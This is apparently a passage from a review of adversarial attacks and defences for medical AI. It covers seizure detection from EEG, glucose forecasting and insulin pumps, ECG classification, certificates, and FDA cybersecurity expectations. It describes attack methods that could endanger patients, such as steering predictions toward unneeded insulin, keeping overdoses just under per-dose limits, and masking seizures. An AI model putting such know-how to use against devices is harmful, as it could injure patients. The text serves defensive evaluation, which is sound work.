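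Mohammadi and Zarei suggest filtering the signal before normalising it, and normalising with a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extreme values. Filtering first is not enough by itself. EEGNet already does this, but its filter lets through everything from 0.5 to 40 hertz, including part of the contact noise, and EEGNet did worse than SeizureTransformer at every noise level.

Somebody who wanted to hide seizures could loosen an electrode without knowing anything about the model. A neurologist would see a 200-microvolt disturbance in the trace but would probably blame the electrode.

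### Noise and attack at the same strength

The audit also allows a rough comparison between ordinary noise and a worst-case change. On the Temple recordings, an attack that changed every sample by 5% of the channel's standard deviation cut F1 by 0.56 for SeizureTransformer and 0.53 for EEGNet. White noise 20 decibels below the signal, or 10% of its amplitude, was twice as large as the attack but lowered no detector's F1 by more than 0.03.

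The 5% attack lowered EEGNet's estimated probability of a seizure from 0.90 to 0.12 in one window that contained a seizure. It raised the estimate from 0.05 to 0.89 in another window, of ordinary EEG. The altered traces overlapped the originals almost exactly.

The noise was added to the raw recording, while the attack was added to the network's input after filtering and normalisation. EEGNet's filter removes about 70% of the power of white noise, which lowers it by 5 decibels. If the filter removes little of the EEG itself, the noise reaches the network 25 decibels below the signal, at almost the same level as the attack. The noise lowered EEGNet's score by 0.02 on the Temple recordings, so the difference in entry point doesn't explain the gap. The attack does more damage because it pushes every sample in the direction that most increases the network's error, as in the linear model of a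 heart trace.

Noise much stronger than the attack can do similar damage. White noise as strong as the signal, with twenty times the amplitude of the attack, lowered EEGNet's score by 0.47 but SeizureTransformer's by only 0.11.

The attack took one step, so these results give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker with the same access could do. When Mohammadi and Zarei doubled the size of the suppressing attack from 5% to 10%, SeizureTransformer's F1 rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.11. Every perturbation allowed at 5% is also allowed at 10%, so a better search would have done at least as much damage at 10%. They wrote a ten-step PGD attack but left it out because of the computing time.

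The figures may instead overstate what an attacker could achieve by altering an actual recording. EEGNet reads four-second windows that start one second apart, so most seconds of EEG appear in four windows. The attack computed a separate perturbation for each window, but a recording can contain only one version of each second.

### Warnings of low blood glucose

Researchers usually score glucose forecasts by root mean squared error (RMSE), an average error that gives large misses more weight. But most readings come from uneventful hours, so a model can have a small RMSE and still fail to predict clinically important drops in glucose.

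*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) evaluated glucose forecasters using data from four clinical trials with 643 participants, 132 of whom were held out for testing. Each forecaster's alarm threshold was set to give about two false alarms per patient-day. A warning counted only if it came at least 15 minutes before glucose fell below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual limit for hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose). Fifteen minutes leaves time to eat something. Missed lows stay in the denominator, which avoids the problem with the median delay in the seizure audit.

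On average, the forecasters gave such a warning for 67.6% of ordinary lows but only 49.5% of lows that began within half an hour of an insulin bolus (a single larger dose, such as people take with meals). Taking a second bolus while the first is still working is a known cause of hypoglycaemia.

In one trial, the forecaster with the lowest RMSE (22.0 mg/dL) gave timely warning of 65.6% of the glucose lows after a bolus. A simpler model, DLinear, had an RMSE of 23.1 mg/dL and gave timely warning of 86.6%. With only 24 test patients, the difference could be chance, but RMSE alone clearly wasn't enough to tell which model was better at warning.

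DLinear forecasts each signal separately, so its glucose forecast is the same whether the pump delivers no insulin or four times the usual amount. A forecaster like this can warn a patient of low glucose but can't help choose an insulin dose.

Namazi and Shakeri tested glucose forecasters on simulated patients by changing the pump's background insulin and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Several forecasters got the direction of the glucose change wrong in more than 90% of cases, which makes them poor guides to dosing. Automatic pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a model trained on their records can learn to associate more insulin with higher glucose. Nobody had attacked these models, and their RMSE had not revealed the fault. A robustness test that measured only how far an attacker could raise the RMSE would miss it too.

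### One wild reading or a steady bias

In a closed-loop pump, each output changes the next input. A simple rule for correcting high glucose is

D = (G − T) / S − I

D is the dose in units, G is the sensor's reading, T is the target, S is the fall in glucose that one unit causes, and I is the insulin already delivered that has yet to act. If D is negative, the pump gives no dose. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL, one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and background insulin exactly balances the glucose the body produces.

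Suppose the patient's true glucose is 110 mg/dL and one reading comes in at 400. The rule gives a dose of (400 − 110)/50 = 5.8 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 290 mg/dL, far more than the patient has. But glucose can't rise by 290 mg/dL in five minutes, so a check on the rate of change rejects the reading and the patient isn't harmed.

Now suppose instead that a faulty sensor has read 50 too high since the day the patient put it in. At a true glucose of 110 it reads 160, which is perfectly ordinary, and the pump delivers one extra unit. The true value falls to 60 and the reading settles at 110. In general, a sensor with a constant bias b leads the pump to stop correcting when

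g + b = T, so g = T − b

where g is the true glucose. The patient is now hypoglycaemic while the display shows a perfect value. An alarm set for readings below 70 would not sound until the true value fell below 20.

The choice of norm determines which of the two changes is larger. In the L-infinity norm, the single wild reading is nearly six times the size of the bias. In the L2 norm over a day of 288 readings, the bias is almost three times as large as the wild reading, at about 850 against 290. Neither norm measures the effect on the patient, which is nothing for the wild reading and hypoglycaemia for the bias.

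Random errors would do less harm than a systematic bias of the same size because many of them cancel. In *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, a simulation based on 43 commercial glucose meters, Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017) found that a meter's systematic bias affected patients' long-term average glucose and how often they had severe hypoglycaemia.

Large, steady biases occur without an attacker. In *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, a trial with 18 participants, one sensor read 75 to 175 mg/dL too low on two consecutive checks. In late 2025, the FDA warned that certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors were reading falsely low, which could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. By 14 November, the manufacturer had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated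 with the problem. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* later reported 860 injuries and seven deaths.

### Attacks on glucose predictors

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) attacked a neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. They used records from six people with type 1 diabetes, each with about 10,000 readings for training and 2,500 for testing. Their attacker intercepts the sensor's Bluetooth link and can alter only the glucose readings. The attacker can also read meals and insulin doses from the phone, but doesn't know the model's structure or parameters.

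The goal was a prediction of high glucose when the true value was normal or low, so that the app would recommend insulin. Software searched for altered readings between a lower limit and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the data. The lower limit was 125 for a fasting patient and 180 after a meal, because doctors count readings above these as high. Success varied widely between patients:

| True glucose | Success, fasting | Success, after a meal |
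|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

These perturbations are large. To make a reading of 60 mg/dL look high after a meal, the attacker has to raise it by at least 120 mg/dL. A model that predicts high glucose from a run of high readings is arguably working correctly, as with SCAR's forged heart attacks. Replacing every reading with a constant 200 mg/dL would test whether the attack needed a search. The experiment also ended at the prediction, so it did not measure the resulting dose or the effect on the patient.

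A 2025 follow-up, *Learning from the Good Ones*, came closer to measuring harm. For each moment of an attack on 12 patients, it computed

R = S × (y − f)²

The score is S × (f − y)², where y is the prediction without the attack, f is the prediction with it, and S is a weight for the kind of mistake. The worst mistake, predicting high glucose for a patient whose glucose is low, has a weight of 64. For a patient whose glucose is normal, predicting high has a weight of 32 and predicting low has a weight of 2. Moving a prediction from 90 to 210 therefore scores 32 × 120² = 460,800, while moving it from 100 to 60 scores 2 × 40² = 3,200.

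The ranking makes sense for a single insulin dose, because an overdose can kill within hours. But Elnawawy and colleagues chose the weights without access to specialists, and the formula scores each moment separately, so it can't represent the danger of going without insulin for a day. The FreeStyle sensors erred in the direction that carries the lowest weight, and the FDA was concerned about prolonged low readings.

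The follow-up also tested anomaly detectors, which screen readings before they reach the model. One detector missed more attacks on a patient whose glucose was often abnormal, because false high readings resembled that patient's real ones. An average over all patients would hide this difference. When Elnawawy and colleagues trained the detector on only the three patients who were hardest to attack, the share of false readings it caught rose by 27.5% in relative terms.

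Another detector missed no false readings with every training method tested. A detector that flagged every reading would also miss none, so that result means little without the number of false alarms. At 288 readings a day, wrongly flagging 5% of them would interrupt the patient about 14 times a day.

In *ROAST* (2026), the same group extended the method to predictions of sepsis and of death in hospital. On average, the share of attacks caught rose by 16.2% for black-box attacks and 3.9% for white-box ones. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the screening software and didn't try to evade it.

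### Attacks on the dose itself

A pump can also check each dose against a maximum, but this has the same weakness as checking each reading. *ReLUSyn* (2021) describes an attack on a small neural network that sets insulin doses from the last 37 glucose readings and 37 doses. The attacker changes the inputs so that the network repeatedly sets doses slightly below the permitted maximum. Each dose passes the check, but the total is dangerous.

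Simulation can show how such an attack affects the patient. *KnowSafe* (2023) ran 17,640 simulations of 12.5 hours each on 20 virtual patients. In some, software froze the sensor's readings or added a constant to them while keeping every value within the accepted range. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* presents a virtual patient that runs in real time for testing the safety and security of diabetes devices. The virtual patient produces a new glucose value every minute, and for 30 simulated people these values stayed close to those of the standard simulator.

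*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) measured an attack by its effect on simulated patients. Its pump software lets a neural network give insulin before a meal. The network can give at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than a simple formula that reacts only to measured glucose would give.

Venugopalan and colleagues report time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Doctors recommend at least 70%. With a normally functioning network and no limit, 21 virtual patients averaged 88%. When the researchers multiplied every dose by ten, time in range fell to zero and the patients were hypoglycaemic throughout. With the limit in place, the same overdosing network kept them in range 78% of the time. That average doesn't show how much of the other 22% was too low rather than too high, which matters because low glucose can kill faster.

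The tests covered only extreme attacks and assumed that the sensor was accurate. A steady sensor bias would get past the limit, because the simple formula uses the same sensor readings as the network and would also calculate a dose for the false value.

GlucOS has a second check, which compares how fast glucose is falling with how fast it should fall after the insulin delivered. If the gap reaches 30 mg/dL per hour, the pump stops. A constant bias drops out of this comparison:

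(g₂ + b) − (g₁ + b) = g₂ − g₁

The patient's glucose falls exactly as the extra unit predicts, so the check finds nothing wrong.

Detecting the bias takes a measurement that doesn't depend on the sensor, such as a finger-stick test. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases*, a review about people with inherited disorders that also cause low glucose, calls that test mandatory when the sensor's reading approaches the low limit or when the patient has symptoms, whatever the display shows. The sensor that reads 50 too high displays 110 when the true value is 60, so only the symptoms would prompt a test.

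## Whether defences and guarantees built for images hold for medical signals

Premise 6 is that a model which passes the usual tests is safer. A model can pass because it resists attacks or because the attack was too weak to find its errors, and the score can be the same in both cases. Researchers try to distinguish the two with an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get around it. Several of the ECG and EEG defences below were never tested this way.

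### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues trained their image networks on attacked examples. This adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD searches for the inner maximum, and the training adjusts θ to keep the loss small even there.

Wiedeman and Wang tried this on the single-lead PhysioNet recordings and on twelve-lead recordings with nine possible labels from CPSC 2018, a Chinese competition. Each of their ensembles had three networks. They trained against PGD, with a bound of 10 for PhysioNet and 0.025 for CPSC, where the voltages run from −1 to 1. They then used the smooth attack, adapted to target all three networks:

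| Data and bound | Ordinary ensemble | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet, unaltered | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| PhysioNet, ε = 10 | 68.9% | 79.5% |
| PhysioNet, ε = 50 | 3.3% | 59.2% |
| PhysioNet, ε = 100 | 0.6% | 17.2% |
| CPSC, unaltered | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| CPSC, ε = 0.025 | 29.1% | 40.4% |
| CPSC, ε = 0.05 | 7.5% | 21.8% |

The training helped a great deal on PhysioNet and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings, but on CPSC it reduced that accuracy by 22 points. The training breaks even when attacked recordings make up a share p = a / (a + r) of the total, where a is the accuracy lost on unaltered recordings and r is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. That share is about two-thirds for CPSC at ε = 0.025 and about 4% for PhysioNet at ε = 10.

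Wiedeman and Wang think their networks were too small for the harder task. Their CPSC scores for the adversarially trained ensemble are the same under ordinary PGD and the smooth attack at all four bounds they tried, so one set may have been copied by mistake. The break-even share stays above half whichever attack produced the scores.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered EEG as well, according to *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025). Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, suspect that differences between people and recording sessions are to blame. They first align each session:

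R = (1/N) Σ XₙXₙᵀ,  X̃ₙ = R^(−1/2) Xₙ

Xₙ is one recording, with a row for each electrode. R describes how strong the electrodes' signals are and how they vary together, averaged over the session's N recordings. With a single electrode, the formula would divide the signal by its typical size.

Adversarial training on the aligned recordings made three kinds of network more accurate and more robust in tests on five datasets, with AutoAttack among the attacks. But the alignment of a new session depends on the incoming recordings, so someone who alters the early ones also changes how the software transforms the later ones.

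*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) extended adversarial training to settings where each person's EEG stays private. Each person's computer trains a copy of the network and sends only the parameters to a central server. The method beat 14 others on accuracy and robustness without any calibration recordings from the person it was tested on. Even after training, it normalises each batch of recordings by that batch's own mean and spread, so its output for one recording can depend on the others in the batch.

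### Hidden gradients

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the model's loss to find harmful perturbations. A defence can therefore stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, without removing any of those perturbations. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can make it look perfectly robust when tested with PGD, even though its labels and the perturbations that would change them stay the same. Suppose the network originally scores an ECG 0.2 above the threshold for atrial fibrillation. The scaled score is 200 above the threshold, where the usual loss is so close to zero that a computer rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. With a zero gradient, PGD stays at its starting point. An attacker who notices this can divide the scores by 1,000, compute the perturbation on a substitute model, or use an attack that needs only the labels.

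Some results should make a reader suspect masking or a faulty test:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack with the same bound.
- An attacker who sees only the labels does better than one who sees the whole model.
- Accuracy rises as the bound grows.
- The model is more accurate under attack than on unaltered data.

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) describes a small network that identifies four imagined movements from EEG spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is over time. The network classified 88.2% of unaltered recordings correctly. A version the paper calls robust scored 100%, 99.99% and 99.94% under FGSM attacks with bounds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every spectrogram the same flat grey, which would reduce any classifier's accuracy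 to about 25%. The 99.94% score therefore means that FGSM failed to find a perturbation that certainly exists.

One possible cause is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network trained on such examples can learn to predict the label from the perturbation. The results of another network in the comparison fit this explanation. It scored 24.9% on unaltered recordings, no better than guessing, but 44.7% under attack at ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and Hossain instead credit the spectrograms, consistent training and averaging over several networks.

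The 2021 defence in *ECG-ATK-GAN* was 99.2% accurate on MIT-BIH, a collection of labelled heartbeats, and 98.4% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.01. Accuracy fell to 71.9% under HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's output labels. This could be a sign of masking, but the HopSkipJump perturbations were also much noisier, and the paper prefers that explanation. A more basic problem is that *ECG-ATK-GAN* seems to have made the attacked copies of the training and test heartbeats before training the model. If so, the finished model was never tested on attacks computed against it.

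Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, checked for masking more carefully. They wanted to know whether shrinking an EEG network to fit a small device makes it more robust. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and quantising stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. They used recordings of four imagined movements from nine people and attacked with PGD at ε = 0.005, or roughly half a percent of the signal's standard deviation:

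| Version of EEGNet | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| Quantised | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 70% of the weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |

Rounding inside a quantised network can hide its gradient, so Rehman and Shafique also attacked the quantised network with perturbations computed on the original. These left it 22.8% accurate, slightly more than the direct attack did, as expected. They also restarted PGD from five random points, and in a pilot test, accuracy under PGD was the same after 10, 20 and 50 steps.

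In the last row of the table, the network seems almost immune to attack only because its predictions were already no better than guesses. Mohammadi and Zarei had the same problem with a weak seizure detector.

### Limits on sensitivity

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A network with a small L can't amplify a small perturbation into a large change in its score.

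Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, built the last part of their network from units that compute

u = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

where x is the unit's input, w its stored weights and b a constant. If no xᵢ changes by more than ε, u can't change by more than ε either. The same holds for any stack of such units. A label is then safe if its score leads the next one by more than 2ε.

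However, these units receive features from an ordinary network, which has no such limit. The design therefore gives no guarantee for the whole system, from heart trace to label. Chen and colleagues added adversarial training and tested the system on MIT-BIH heartbeats with 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 92.4% without an attack, 85.3% at ε = 0.1, 53.3% at 0.2 and 23.2% at 0.3.

The paper summarises these results as a robust accuracy of 91.03%. This matches the geometric mean of the accuracy without an attack (92.44%) and the average accuracy over bounds up to 0.1 (89.64%). But the paper gives 0.3 as the upper limit for the bounds, and the same calculation over that full range gives about 78%.

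The results on CPSC show several signs of masking. Accuracy was 84.9% on unaltered recordings. At ε = 0.01, PGD left it unchanged and FGSM raised it to 86.7%, but a momentum attack, in which each step keeps part of the previous direction, cut it to 61.3%. PGD with ten times the bound only reduced accuracy to 74.7%, although the true accuracy at that bound is at most 61.3%, since a larger bound can only help the attacker. Under the smooth attack, accuracy rose as the bound grew.

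The special units may be the cause. Each one's output depends only on the input with the largest difference, so its gradient is zero for all the other inputs and gives PGD little information about how to change them. Chen and colleagues do not describe an attack designed to account for this.

### Ensembles that disagree

An ensemble protects against transfer attacks only if its members have different weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang tried two ways to make the members differ. One penalises a network during training if its internal features can be predicted from those of the networks trained before it. The other gives some networks only part of the input's frequency spectrum.

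In a 2022 test that aimed the smooth attack at one member of a three-network ensemble, splitting the spectrum more than doubled accuracy at ε = 50. The version of the study published in December 2024 adapted the attack to switch to a different network at each step. Accuracy was then 3.3% for the ordinary ensemble and 2.9% for the split-spectrum ensemble, so the apparent gain had depended on attacking only one of the three networks. Penalising similar features did slightly better, at 12.1%.

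Disagreement between an ensemble's members can still indicate that a prediction may be wrong. An ensemble that combined both methods was only 3.9% accurate under the adapted attack at ε = 50, but its members often disagreed when they were wrong. Wiedeman and Wang count a prediction as a good outcome if it is either correct and confident or wrong and flagged as uncertain. Averaged over all thresholds for flagging uncertainty, this ensemble had a good outcome 66% of the time, compared with 19% for the ordinary ensemble.

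A hospital could send the flagged recordings to a cardiologist. But the attack was designed only to produce wrong labels. An attacker who knew about the flag could also search for perturbations that make all three networks give the same wrong answer, and nobody has shown how well the flag would work against such an attack.

### Cleaning the input and using the shape of a heartbeat

Another defence removes the perturbation before the input reaches the model. In image research, the best-known recent version adds noise to a picture and then removes the noise with an image generator. Standard attacks failed against it at first because the gradients vanished or exploded, the computation needed too much memory and the cleaning was random. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes a successful attack designed to overcome these obstacles. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023)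 handles the randomness by averaging over 20 random draws at each step. Ono and colleagues used the same method for unknown arrival times.

A filter that removes jagged noise from an ECG leaves a smooth adversarial perturbation almost unchanged, because the perturbation resembles part of a heartbeat.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, proposed in December 2025 to build the shape of a heartbeat into the model. Their network splits each ECG into two codes. One describes the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and the other describes the background. A mask M, which is 1 during the waves and 0 elsewhere, enforces the split through the training loss

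‖(x − x̂) ⊙ M‖² + α ‖(x − x̂_b) ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

Here x̂ is the trace rebuilt from both codes, x̂_b is the trace rebuilt from the background code alone, ⊙ is sample-by-sample multiplication, and α is a weight. Training also combines the heartbeat code of one trace with the background code of another and requires the heartbeat code to stay the same. The diagnosis is meant to depend on the heartbeat code.

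They compared six methods on PTB-XL, a public collection of twelve-lead ECGs, using the smooth attack:

| Method | F1, unaltered | F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

The denoiser did worse than no defence at all. CPR did better than either form of cleaning but clearly worse than adversarial training. Jia and Liao object that adversarial training takes too much computation, but the extra computation is needed only during training. Wiedeman and Wang spent six extra hours on an ensemble that had taken about 18 hours to train. CPR also uses one-step adversarial examples in its own training, so it isn't a full alternative to adversarial training.

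Jia and Liao don't give the bound for these scores or describe an attack adapted to CPR. CPR matches randomised smoothing only in F1 score and has no certificate, although they say it matches smoothing's certified robustness. Their proof treats the encoder as a linear function and covers only changes outside the mask, so it doesn't cover an attacker who alters a P wave or the start of a T wave, which are inside the mask. In atrial fibrillation, the stretches between beats also often contain a fine irregular ripple that a model should not learn to ignore.

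Physiological knowledge can also be built into a separate check on a device's actions. *KnowSafe*, a guard for automated insulin pumps, was tested against a simulated attacker who knew its design and parameters and paused whenever the next step would trigger an alarm. The guard kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every simulation, while a guard that predicted only one step ahead failed in 76.8% of 6,545 hazardous cases. The test was adaptive, but pausing is a simple form of adaptation, and a more patient attacker might search for a sequence of small changes that never comes close to triggering the alarm.

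### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Even a good adaptive attack can miss a perturbation that would change the model's prediction. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated bound will change it, even one from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for almost any classifier f. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise at each sample follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top label has a probability p above one half, it stays the same for every perturbation whose L2 norm is below

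R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is therefore 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) and *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) apply randomized smoothing to time series.

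If the software has rescaled an ECG to a standard deviation of 1, the radius limits the attacker as follows:

| Top-class probability | R for σ = 0.25 | Change per sample if spread over 3,000 samples | Change per sample if confined to 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.1% of a standard deviation | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.4% | 14% |

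A QRS complex lasts about a tenth of a second, or 30 samples at 300 samples a second. If the signal's standard deviation is 200 microvolts, a certified radius of 0.58 covers a change of about 2 microvolts to every sample in the recording, or 21 microvolts to every sample in one complex. Han and colleagues' attack appears to allow changes of up to 10 microvolts per sample. A change of that size to every sample has a norm of 2.7, nearly five times the certified radius.

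The software has to estimate p. In the standard procedure, described in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), it counts the labels from the noisy copies, calculates a lower confidence limit for p, and abstains if that limit isn't above one half. Even if all the copies agree, 100 copies give a radius of only 0.37 at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies the radius is 0.95, so a thousand times the computation gives about two and a half times the radius. A larger σ also increases R, but noise with σ = 0.25 is already 50 microvolts in this example, half the height of a small P wave.

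For a clinician, the certificate means that no change to this recording smaller than R would have changed the software's answer. The answer can still be wrong, because a model that confidently misses atrial fibrillation gets a certificate for "normal".

Many harmless changes also fall outside the certified radius. Delaying a single tall R wave by one sample has a norm of about 2, more than three times the radius. A much larger radius could be harmful, because flattening the P waves in ten beats has a norm of only about 6. A certificate for "normal" that covered this change would prove that the software still outputs "normal" when those P waves are gone.

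A model with a small certified radius may still be robust. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) notes that the true robustness of classifiers is often at least twice the certified value.

### A certificate that held while accuracy collapsed

Some certificates say even less about the label. In July 2026, Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested one on EEGNet with the same nine people's recordings of imagined movements that Rehman and Shafique used. The certificate states that

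‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ L ε

m(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the four movements, and L is an upper limit on its sensitivity. Under PGD at ε = 0.25, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, from 59.4% to 33.7%, and the certificate held for all nine people. At ε = 1 accuracy was about 3%, and it still held.

The certificate can hold even when an attack changes the label, because it limits how far the scores move but not which one is highest. Suppose the scores are 3.0 for "left hand", the correct label, and 2.0 for "right hand", and L is 20. At ε = 0.25, the scores may move by up to Lε = 5. An attack that changes them to 2.4 and 2.6 moves them only 0.85, well within the limit, but the model now wrongly predicts "right hand".

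If L is calculated correctly, the inequality is true of any network under any attack, so passing this check tells a hospital nothing about a particular decoder. A useful certificate has to compare the possible movement with the lead of the top score. The label is safe if

lead > √2 · L ε

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which one score falls as much as another rises. In the example, the lead is 1 and the right-hand side is about 7. Bindra also applied this stricter test, which certified none of the recordings at any bound above zero.

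Bindra acknowledges that part of the problem is a loose value of L, which comes from multiplying the limits of all the layers. If five layers can each triple a change, L is 3⁵ = 243, even if no real recording triggers the worst case in all five. A tighter calculation might certify some recordings, but nobody has tested this for EEG decoders.

Ordinary faults did similar damage. Silencing some of the electrodes, at a severity of 0.25 on Bindra's scale, reduced performance by 24.5 points. Losing an electrode is a large change by any norm, so a certificate for small perturbations wouldn't cover it.

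### Defences outside the model

A photograph usually arrives with nothing to check it against. A medical device often has several sensors on the same body, and its maker controls much of the path from the skin to the software. This allows defences that work even if the model is fragile:

| Attacker | Second sensor | Signing at capture | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends interference into the leads | Often detects it | No protection | Weakens it |
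| Alters data on a radio link, phone or server | Detects it if only one signal changes | Detects it | No protection |
| Puts the device on a different person | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Controls the device or its secret key | Little protection | No protection | No protection |
| Poisons stored training data | Little protection | Detects altered recordings, but not false labels unless someone signs those too | No protection |

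A watch that records both ECG and PPG can check that each electrical beat is followed by a pulse at the wrist a fraction of a second later. If an attacker injects false beats into the ECG circuit, as Ono and colleagues did, no pulse follows them. But a real premature beat may come so early that the heart has barely filled, and the pulse is then too weak to detect. Software that discarded every beat without a pulse would therefore miss some of the arrhythmias it is supposed to find.

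Checking an ECG against PPG also covers only what the two signals share. PPG shows when the heart beats but not whether the ST segment is raised, so it wouldn't expose SCAR's forged heart attacks. Checking whether the limb leads add up correctly is better for detecting those, unless the attacker has kept the sum consistent.

**Authenticating data at capture.** The sensor can calculate a short code from the recording, its own serial number, the time and a secret key, and send the code with the data. The receiver checks the code before passing the data to the model. The check fails if even one sample changes by one quantisation step, however plausible the change is. The serial number and time also let the receiver detect a recording copied from another device or replayed from an earlier date.

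An authentication code on each reading would stop the attack on Bluetooth glucose readings that Elnawawy and colleagues studied. Their anomaly detector only flags readings that look suspicious, but a valid code shows that a reading was not changed in transit, provided that the sensor creates the code. If the phone creates it instead, malicious software on the phone can alter the reading first. Filtering or compressing a recording also invalidates the code, so the software has to check the code before doing either.

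Authentication can't show that nobody manipulated the original voltage or reading. Venugopalan and colleagues point out that somebody could influence a glucose model by serving its user food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate. Every reading would still be genuine and correctly signed.

Watermarking, which hides information in the waveform, is not a substitute for a code stored beside the recording, which leaves the waveform unchanged. In *ECGGuard*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid 16 bits in each 2.8-second stretch of ECG to keep each recording linked to its patient. They use no secret key and don't claim to prevent forgery. The watermark also perturbs the signal. Without a safeguard in training, it cut a classifier's sensitivity to abnormal beats from the lower chambers by 35.0 percentage points. With the safeguard, the loss was 1.6 points, but it was 10.3 points for classifiers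 not used to train the watermark.

Short leads wrapped in a conductive shield pick up less interference. A shield that reduces interference by 20 decibels cuts the unwanted voltage to a tenth, so an attacker at the same distance needs a hundred times the transmitter power to compensate. Shielding helps against an attacker across the room but not against one who can touch the electrodes. No shield can fully enclose the electrodes because they must touch the skin, and the body itself picks up radio signals.

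## What regulators ask device makers to assume and to show

A company that authenticates its recordings and shields its leads must still convince a regulator before it can sell the device. Official texts in the United States and the European Union now mention attacks on AI models, but they differ in legal force, and none specifies how large a perturbation a heart-rhythm model must withstand.

### The US duty on connected devices

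Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, defines a "cyber device" as one that contains software its maker installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that applies to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan for finding, disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale;
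- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and release patches, urgently if a flaw could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components;
- comply with any further requirements that the health secretary sets by regulation.

The section doesn't mention AI or define "reasonable assurance". FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" as including devices with Bluetooth or a USB port, even if the maker never meant them to go online. The duties apply when a company files an application, including one to change an existing product, so an old device that never needs a new application can stay on sale without meeting them.

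### FDA's threat model

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains what the agency wants to see in an application. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, some of the revisions align the guidance with new quality-management rules. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from it needs other evidence of security. FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to stop a recently identified threat. If the maker can't supply adequate data, FDA would probably refuse to clear the product.

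FDA recommends a threat model that covers the whole system, from the supply chain to the device's disposal. Makers choose their own method and explain the choice. They also state their assumptions about where people will use the device, and FDA says these should include that hospital networks are hostile and that an adversary can "alter, drop, and replay packets". Under that assumption, the attacker can reach any input recording that crosses a network, which is part of premise 3. The assumption does not cover whether the attacker knows the model.

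FDA's position on likelihood also bears on premise 4, that an attacker would choose this method. FDA holds that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents, so makers should assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. The lack of confirmed perturbation attacks on hospitals is therefore a poor reason to leave such attacks out of a threat model. A maker can still argue that an attack would be very hard to carry out. But if a hired tester succeeds, FDA expects the weakness to become easier to exploit as the device ages.

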